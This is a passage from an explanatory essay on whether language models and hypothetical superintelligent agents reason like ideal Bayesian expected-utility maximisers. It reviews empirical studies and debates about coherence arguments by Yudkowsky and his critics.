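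The theorem assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training data perfectly, so it describes an ideal predictor of text. Xie and colleagues tested real networks by training small ones on artificial documents from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 4-layer transformer gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, a 16-layer transformer 85 per cent and an LSTM 96 per cent. A predictor that knew the concept would have scored 100 per cent, so the test measures how closely each network approached the ideal. The 4-layer transformer failed on concepts that were missing from its training data, and reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent.

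### Forecasts that drift without new evidence

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later Bayesian accounts. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a property that any such account would need.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 15 of 50 tosses. A Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 16/52 on the next toss, or about 31 per cent. Now let the Bayesian imagine the 51st toss before forecasting the 52nd. The forecast rises to 17/53 after an imagined head and falls to 16/53 after an imagined tail. On average it doesn't change:

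$$\frac{16}{52} \times \frac{17}{53} + \frac{36}{52} \times \frac{16}{53} = \frac{16}{52}$$

This is the martingale property. In general, if $z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

If a Bayesian regards the order of the data as irrelevant, filling in missing data from their own predictions will not, on average, change their forecast. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the invented results shift the model's average forecast, the model is treating them as evidence.

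Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations and had them generate many possible continuations. They checked whether the values drifted along each continuation, and whether later values depended on earlier ones in the way the property requires. A model failed if its result fell outside the range that covered 95 per cent of a true Bayesian predictor's results. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

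| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

Long continuations are a harsh test because small faults accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations.

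They also checked whether the models became more certain at the rate a Bayesian would. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias roughly halves when the number of tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses.

The martingale test checks whether a model's forecasts, rather than its choices, exactly match a Bayesian's. A forecaster that ignores the coin and always answers 50 per cent would pass, so passing proves little. A failure shows only that the model isn't a Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Order matters in most text, so even an ideal Bayesian might expect a trend in a list of numbers and fail the test. A failure would still be a problem for the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients doesn't matter. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results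 may not hold for current ones.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns from someone's choices. In each of five rounds with a simulated traveller, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A traveller could have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or none, which gives 624 types of traveller with at least one preference.

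With so few types, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The Bayesian Assistant does this, starting with all types equally likely and updating their probabilities after each choice. On new sets of flights, it picked the traveller's favourite 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. After five rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 42 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 per cent and Llama 3 70B 58 per cent. Human volunteers, who saw only 48 of the types, scored 47 per cent. Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. A model that follows this rule will predictably disappoint a traveller who cares more about avoiding stops.

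Qiu and colleagues then gave three smaller models further training on sample conversations. In one version, the assistant in the conversations always gave the correct answer. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round. The extra training covered only flights, so the last two columns show how well the skill transferred to other tasks.

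| Model | Extra training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

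The model learns better from Bayesian guesses than from correct answers, probably because the correct answer often depends on facts the conversation hasn't revealed. After one round, the evidence may fit both a traveller who wants low prices and one who wants few stops. Correct answers then train the model to make a distinction it can't make from the evidence, while the Bayesian guess always follows from what the traveller has already chosen.

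The skill transferred only partly from flights to shopping, where models trained directly on shopping data did better than those trained on flights. On flights, the best retrained model came within 5 points of the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy. But the retrained models made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant only about 80 per cent of the time.

The retrained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant when the travellers were 500 real people. The Assistant's calculations were exact, but it wrongly assumed that people always choose in line with their stated preferences. The models without extra training also did well with real people from the start, because most people have predictable tastes, such as preferring low prices, but they didn't improve over the rounds.

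### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The flight experiments test whether a model can learn someone else's preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's own choices fit a single utility function. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

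To allow for inconsistent answers, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

If $x$ has an average of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict others.

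The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, at the average utility of its possible results. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

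*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reached 93.6 per cent, so size no longer makes much difference on this measure. However, the paper argues that a gap exists between these utilities and how the models behave.

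The researchers derive the utilities from the model's choices, so a good fit means only that the model chooses like some expected-utility maximiser. This is an exact-match test in which the ideal agent may have any values, including terrible ones.

One criticism is that the method forces models to express preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances, and between 48.2 and 100 per cent of stated preferences were then neutral, depending on the model. A complete ranking may therefore result partly from requiring models to answer "A" or "B".

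Another criticism is that inconsistency may not be just random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses $x$ over $y$ 70 per cent of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80 per cent of the time should choose $x$ over $z$ at least 80 per cent of the time. The choices of gpt-oss-20b in moral dilemmas violated this condition, and its preferences were inconsistent even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. The paper concludes that several rankings predict such choices better than one ranking with noise.

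The paper claims that every noisy utility model meets this condition, but the one Mazeika and colleagues used can violate it. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives a 60 per cent chance of choosing $x$ over $y$, 84 per cent for $y$ over $z$, and only 69 per cent for $x$ over $z$. Violations of the condition therefore do not rule out a single utility function with unequal noise. Frequent cycles would be stronger evidence against such a function, since the formula rules out majority preferences that run in a circle.

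*Utility Engineering* itself contains some evidence against coherence. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. For example, an agent that divides a reward's value by $1 + 0.2t$ when the reward is $t$ months away prefers 1,100 dollars in eleven months to 1,000 dollars in ten. If it applies the same curve ten months later, it prefers 1,000 dollars immediately to 1,100 dollars in a month. Its ranking is consistent at any one moment, but it will predictably reverse its own plans.

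Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what other people want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This matters for any assistant that estimates a customer's utility function from such answers and uses it to make bookings.

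### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can give a wrong answer because it always makes the same mistake, or because its answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each kind contributes. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". This differs from coherence among beliefs or preferences, so "inconsistent share" is a clearer name here.

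Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model whose answers average 110, with a variance of 25, has a mean squared error of 125 (100 from squared bias and 25 from variance), so its inconsistent share is 20 per cent. A better model averages 102 with a variance of 16. Its error is 4 + 16 = 20, but its inconsistent share is 80 per cent. Bias and variance are both lower in the better model, but the inconsistent share is higher because squared bias fell proportionally more.

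Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The inconsistent share was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning, which were generally harder. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the inconsistent share fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

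In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the transformers learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

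These results bear on the third reading of "as if", that the agent makes no predictable errors. If most of the error is bias, someone who has seen a model answer a question a few times can predict its next mistake. If most of it is variance, the observer can't tell which wrong answer will come next, but can still expect more mistakes on hard questions. The experiments used fixed sets of questions, so they don't measure what an opponent could find by searching for weak points, as KataGo's adversaries did.

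### Whether longer reasoning helps

Hägele and colleagues compared the effect of giving a model a larger reasoning budget with the effect of chance variation in how long it reasons about the same question. On the science questions, a larger budget made all the models more accurate and slightly reduced the inconsistent share of error for all of them except Sonnet 4. Attempts that were longer by chance were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the length would be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. The experiments don't settle this.

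If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a larger budget brings a model closer to the ideal by making it more accurate. There is much less evidence that it makes a model's beliefs more Bayesian. When Qiu and colleagues told models to reason step by step about the flights, the models' recommendations did not improve meaningfully. However, Qiu and colleagues did not try Bayesian teaching on models trained specifically to reason at length, and Falck and colleagues' experiments predate such models.

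Averaging many answers reduces inconsistency more reliably. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. For the better model in the earlier example, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance from 16 to 1 and the error from 20 to 5. But this takes 16 times as much computation, which none of these scores takes into account. Averaging also works only when the model can start again from the same point, so it can't be applied to an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

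## Superintelligent agents and the assumption that they will look rational to us

People who test language models can predict some of their errors, such as recommending the cheapest flight to a traveller who mainly wants to avoid stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody will be able to do this for sufficiently advanced agents. He regards Bayes' rule as a law that every good method must approximate, and he accepts that no physical agent can be an ideal Bayesian. But he thinks people won't be able to say in advance where an advanced agent will depart from the ideal, so they should reason about it as if it didn't. This is the "no predictable error" reading of "as if", applied to agents that nobody has built. Such an agent is usually called a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

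### The argument in four steps

The argument appears in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 for Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI. An agent is coherent if its beliefs and preferences fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Its behaviour is dominated if another available course of action would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Optimisation is any process that makes an agent better at getting results, including design, training, competition and changes the agent makes to itself.

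1. An incoherent agent will behave in a dominated way in some situations.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. An agent powerful enough to matter on a large scale will have gone through strong and general optimisation.
4. People therefore can't predict specific, costly incoherence in such an agent, and should reason about it as if it were coherent.

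An AI can come under pressure to be coherent even if nobody values coherence for its own sake. A programmer who sees an AI waste money will try to stop the waste, even without having heard of expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends this part of the argument against its critics and describes three sources of pressure: an agent has a reason to reform preferences that leave it worse off, its makers have a reason to correct them, and coherent rivals have an advantage over it.

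### The taxi circuit and the two-cent switch

Yudkowsky's first example is an agent in Berkeley that would rather be in San Francisco and pays 50 dollars for a taxi there. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it pays another 50 dollars to go on. But it prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it pays 50 more to return. It has spent 150 dollars to end up where it started, and the same preferences would lead it to repeat the trip.

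No utility function over cities fits these choices. If we measure utility in dollars, the three payments require

$$u(\text{SF}) - u(\text{B}) \ge 50, \quad u(\text{SJ}) - u(\text{SF}) \ge 50, \quad u(\text{B}) - u(\text{SJ}) \ge 50$$

and adding them up gives 0 ≥ 150. The agent would have done better by its own standards if it had stayed in Berkeley, provided that it cares about money and doesn't value the ride itself.

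The second example uses a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, in a simplified form.

| Choice | Gamble A | Gamble B | Most people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million dollars for certain | 90% chance of 5 million dollars | A |
| Second | 10% chance of 1 million dollars | 9% chance of 5 million dollars | B |

If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then for someone who takes A in the first choice, the utility of 1 million dollars must be more than 0.9 times the utility of 5 million. The second choice divides every chance of winning by ten, which doesn't change this comparison, so for someone who takes B there, the utility of 1 million must be less than 0.9 times the utility of 5 million. No utility function over the prizes allows both choices.

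Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch that determines which gamble the agent gets in the second choice. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. Gamble A pays 1 million dollars on 90 to 99, and gamble B pays 5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a cent to move it to B. Then the first die shows a 9. Gamble A now pays 1 million for certain, and gamble B pays 5 million with a 90 per cent chance. These are the gambles from the first choice, so the agent pays another cent to move the switch back.

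If the first die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing and has paid one cent. Whatever the dice show, it ends up one or two cents worse off than if it had never touched the switch. An agent that foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, so this trap works only on agents that don't plan ahead. Philosophers have built more elaborate traps for agents that know every offer in advance.

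### Why a bounded agent can't be perfectly coherent

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent. He gives the example of a theorem and a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely the theorem is to be true, and it answers 30 per cent. They then ask how likely the theorem and the lemma are both to be true, and the agent answers 60 per cent because the lemma shows it a promising route to a proof.

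Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Yet a bounded agent may assign a probability to a theorem, then assign a higher one to the theorem and a useful lemma together. The agent never held both beliefs at once, because seeing the lemma also raised its probability for the theorem. But an observer who compares the two answers can point out that they conflict even though the agent received no new evidence about the world. To rule out such conflicts, the agent would have to consider every useful lemma before answering the first question, which would require logical omniscience.

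Yudkowsky offers two ways to save the argument. The first is that there may be some bounded version of Bayesian rationality that advanced agents will appear to follow exactly. He finds this plausible but admits that nobody knows what that version would be. Logical induction is one attempt, though its guarantees hold only in the limit, not at any particular time.

The second version is that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence. If an error is simple enough for a person to foresee, a powerful agent can foresee it too, and if the error does enough damage, the agent has a reason to correct it. Yudkowsky says any practical conclusions should rest on this version. It allows for cases like the lemma, where an observer may be sure that the agent will sometimes contradict itself, as long as the observer can't say which theorem will expose the problem.

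However, an agent that could correct an error hasn't necessarily done so. KataGo has far more computing power than the amateurs who beat it with rings of stones, but its training didn't lead it to use that power to judge rings correctly.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. The definition has one part for beliefs and one for actions.

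*Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't predict the direction of the agent's errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the agent's estimate of a quantity and $x$ is the true value, then by your own probabilities

$$E_{\text{you}}[\hat{x} - x] = 0$$

A superintelligence might badly misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you had good reason to think its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, the agent could follow the same reasoning and divide its estimate by 1.1.

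The closest existing example is the stock market. Share prices often turn out to be wrong, but someone who claims to predict 10 per cent changes in the prices of large American companies, month after month and from public information, is almost certainly mistaken.

An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips will build a factory that produces a million of them, and you think of a plan that would produce two million. If the agent is efficient relative to you, then it won't build the factory, or your plan has a flaw, or the factory will produce more than you expect. You can't conclude that the agent will use your plan, because it may have a better one.

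An agent can be efficient relative to one observer and not another. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a mistake, an ordinary player should assume they have misunderstood the position, but a grandmaster with hours to study it might be right to disagree. According to Arbital, no known agent is instrumentally efficient relative to all people except in very limited domains, such as noughts and crosses. Companies certainly aren't, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. Those investors could trade the shares but couldn't profit by correcting the mistake themselves, so it lasted for years.

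One commenter on the entry offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The commenter assumes that the superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The reasoning is valid, but the second assumption is almost the same as the conclusion.

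Another commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong property. A system that is much better than people at some important tasks and worse at others could still raise most of the same concerns. The reply is that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but the concept is useful as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very intelligent AI will overlook a plan that a person could find.

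### Incoherence that costs nothing

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem proves that incoherent agents behave in dominated ways, although this claim is often described as a mathematical result. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they only constrain an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem connects dominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

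Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In Thornley's example of incomplete preferences, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. If the agent were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, just as it would prefer one of two ten-dollar pots if a dollar were added to it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, although the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

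This seems to expose the agent to a loss. It could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to take the egg alone. The agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

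Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied with a theorem. If an agent always knows how much it would pay to move from one situation to another, and nobody can make money by leading it through a series of moves back to where it started, then its preferences can't contain a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem, but noted that it rules out cycles without showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes complete preferences. They largely agreed about the mathematics, but Shah still objected that an informal summary of a theorem can't be expected to list every assumption.

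Yudkowsky challenged Thornley to describe agent behaviour that is "incoherent yet not dominated". The choice between the album and the egg may be an example, since whether the agent will swap the album for the egg can depend on what it gave up earlier. But someone who watches only one sequence of trades would conclude that the agent prefers the album to the egg. Bales (2023) suspects in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the argument for complete preferences succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour rather than to describe how the agent decides.

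Bales finds a different gap, in a condition called continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. An agent that violates this condition might pay a cent to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and also a cent to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be unwise, but each payment removes a real risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to some kinds of suffering might behave this way.

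Only some incoherence, such as the taxi circuit, therefore leads to guaranteed losses. According to Arbital, an agent has no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing a type of incoherence that does it no harm. People might be able to predict such incoherence, but they couldn't use it to make the agent worse off.

### Whether optimisation would remove the rest

Removing incoherence has drawbacks too. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Suppose its three members rank three plans as follows.

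| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle like the taxi passenger's, even though each member's preferences are coherent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. The cycles may rarely do them much harm, or majority voting may have advantages that outweigh the harm. Yudkowsky could reply that he already counts companies as inefficient, and that they are therefore weak evidence about agents that have been optimised much more strongly.

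Bales also doubts that coherence offers much protection against exploitation. To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone must know those preferences and be able to make the right offers. People who exploit others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, and a perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all three. A designer with limited time might protect the agent better by teaching it about financial markets than by searching its preferences for cycles.

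An agent that repairs its own preferences may also end up with an outcome that its original preferences rank as worse. Suppose the taxi passenger ends the cycle by giving up its preference for Berkeley over San Jose. It will now pay 100 dollars to travel from Berkeley to San Jose and stay there, even though it originally preferred Berkeley. It may still choose the repair, since the alternative is to pay for taxis forever.

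The last difficulty is computational. An agent that always acted as if it maximised expected utility would in effect have solved problems that are intractable in general, whatever method it used. Kwisthout and colleagues raised the same difficulty for Bayesian models of the mind. Bales accepts that an agent could reduce the difficulty by describing the world more coarsely, or by approximating the ideal only in situations it often meets. He concludes that optimisation will probably push advanced agents towards maximising expected utility, especially where someone is likely to exploit them, but he doesn't say how close they will get. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* warns that the push could be too weak to matter in many cases.

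This weaker conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky's second version of the argument, which also permits incoherence that people can't predict or that does no serious harm. The main question is then whether optimisation removes the seriously harmful errors that people can find.

Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect powerful agents to have undergone strong and general optimisation. The practical ways of creating such an agent tend to involve it, and an agent that became powerful without it would be likely to optimise itself. An exception would require both reasons to fail. They describe one, a system that gets its power from running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware and is prevented from modifying itself or creating other agents.

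These are better reasons to expect strong optimisation than to expect general optimisation. Training corrects errors that show up in training, so a serious error that appears only in other situations can survive a lot of training. Arbital acknowledges that if some process can produce a highly capable agent but is sure to overlook a particular kind of incoherence, the agent may keep that incoherence unless it later removes it itself.

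Yudkowsky makes two other exceptions. He expects at least some highly optimised minds to depart systematically from Bayesian reasoning, because so many designs are possible. He also thinks there may be an undiscovered theory better than probability and expected utility. He doesn't think this possibility would help people predict specific errors, since they would first have to know the better theory. But he advises designers not to let an AI's safety depend on the assumption that it will be coherent.

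### What counts as going in a circle

Richard Ngo, the critic of strong Bayesianism, questions whether anyone could ever observe incoherent behaviour. An agent that spends 150 dollars on a round trip by taxi may simply enjoy the ride. If its utility depends on the whole history of the world, and not just on which city it ends up in, the trip may be exactly what it wants.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can define one that gives 1 to the agent's actual history and 0 to every other. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. The agent is coherent if it wants a different food at each moment. So we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it acts as if it maximised expected utility, unless we also know something about its utility function.

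We could require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo argues that this would exclude many reasonable goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book in every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in the final year might not show whether she succeeded, since the records may be missing or false. The requirement also doesn't settle the taxi case, because the passenger is older and remembers the trip, and so never returns to exactly the same state.

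One reply is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that might shape an agent would select for one over the other. Designers, customers and training programs wouldn't select for the exact pattern in which a robot twitches, so we can't excuse a twitching robot by inventing a utility function for that pattern. They would select against wasting money. On this definition, the claim that an agent is coherent has content, because some behaviour would contradict it. But that content depends on facts about what designers, markets and training reward, which can't be derived from a theorem and have to be established separately.

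### Groups of services and searches for the unknown

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to treating a superintelligence as a single rational agent with a utility function. That model began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he explained that people adopted it when they didn't know what advanced AI would look like, and generalised from the only intelligent actors they knew. In the abstract of the 2019 work, he proposes thinking of AI systems instead as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks.

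For example, one service might design bridges, another check the designs and a third estimate their costs, while people decide what to build. Each service could be efficient at its own task relative to every human engineer, and none would need a goal beyond that task. Their combined decisions might still form a cycle like the board's. But a closely coordinated group of services might act much like one agent, so describing the parts as services doesn't rule out coherent behaviour. In his later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease. He wants the discussion to also include other possible systems, which he calls "open agencies rather than unitary agents".

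*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that even a single superintelligent agent could not be coherent. It reasons that a superintelligence must be able to make new discoveries, and so must pursue goals whose results it can't specify in advance. For example, a scientist's search for alien life might lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting or a Nobel Prize with no further consequences. The scientist has no basis for judging which is most likely, so searching could rank first, fourth or tenth among the options, depending on what happens. The essay concludes that the scientist's preferences are incoherent, but that choosing to search isn't dominated.

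Expected utility theory can handle wide differences between outcomes. Suppose an invasion has a utility of −100 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a peaceful meeting has a utility of 50 and a probability of 0.9 per cent, and the prize has a utility of 1 and a probability of 99 per cent. The decision to search then has an expected utility of −0.1 + 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.34, which gives it a single place in the ranking. These probabilities would be arbitrary on the essay's view, but if the scientist can't assign any, the result is a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album. If the scientist values the search for its own sake, as the essay also suggests, an ordinary utility function can represent that preference.

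The essay's stronger point is that agents aren't logically omniscient. An agent can't list all the results of an investigation before carrying it out, and adding another layer of probabilities doesn't remove this limit. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would exactly match an ideal Bayesian, but it doesn't show that people could predict its errors, because they can't list the results in advance either.

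### Competence, predictable errors and a fixed goal

Discussions of superintelligence often combine the claims that the agent will be highly competent, that people won't be able to predict its errors, and that it will pursue one fixed goal. Each claim can be true without the others. KataGo is far more competent at Go than any human player, but people can predict how it will misjudge a ring of stones. Most investors can't predict errors in the price of a heavily traded share, but the market has no goal. The van planner that always chooses the nearest stop has a fixed aim but pursues it badly, and anyone who knows its rule can predict its errors.

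Yudkowsky assumes high competence, since his argument concerns only agents that are already powerful. The argument supports the claim about predictable errors fairly well, but only if the error would seriously set back the agent's goals, is easy to detect, and arises in situations that the optimisation covered. The observer must also have no relevant information that the agent lacks. For example, someone who has hidden a coin in one of three boxes can easily predict a superintelligence's mistakes about where it is if the superintelligence has no way of finding out.

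The argument gives very little support to the claim about a fixed goal. A coherent agent can have any utility function, including one that few people would recognise as a goal. Von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence also concerns preferences at a single time, and Ngo points out that no coherence theorem of this kind requires an agent to keep the same utility function later.

However, an agent whose preferences change can have a reason to make its goals more stable, but only if it foresees the change and can bind itself to a compromise. Suppose an agent wants a boat this year but knows that next year it will want a garden. It spends 100 dollars on a boat shed this year and 50 dollars on knocking it down next year. A compromise, such as a smaller shed in a different place, might serve both its present and future preferences better.

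Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but not ones based on coherence. For example, people have goals and may build systems to pursue them. Bales suggests that whether an agent fits expected utility theory may matter less than whether it has goals in some broader sense, and what those goals are. He recommends using several models together, including game theory for interactions between agents.

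### Problems beyond any physical agent

An agent with no predictable errors could still fall far short of the ideal. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lists four ways an agent can improve its predictions and what limits each one.

| What the agent improves | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its Bayesian calculations | Perfect accuracy |
| Speed of its calculations | The hardware |
| Prior probabilities | The agent has no basis for improving them without data |
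| Data | No fixed limit, but the agent has to get data from the world |

Benthall uses these limits to argue against a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself until no one can compete with it. In Bostrom's model, intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. If the effort rises with intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall considers what happens if both rise:

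$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

As $I$ increases, the rate approaches $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. If that ratio is 2 units a year, the agent eventually gains about 2 units a year, however intelligent it becomes. Benthall acknowledges that this isn't decisive, because nobody knows how the difficulty really changes.

The limits in the table are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any agent is close to them. The Held-Karp method made the van's route far quicker to find without better hardware or more data. People face the same limits, and an agent doesn't have to reach them to outperform people.

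Some problems would remain unsolvable however much an agent improved. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's choices, and no physical machine could store Blockhead's table. Very distant digits of π and the hardest diagnostic networks are less certain cases, because a superintelligence might discover a faster method.

An agent can also lack information it needs. It can't calculate the exact number of atoms in a distant star from the star's light, and it can't reliably predict a rival that has an equally powerful computer and is trying to surprise it.

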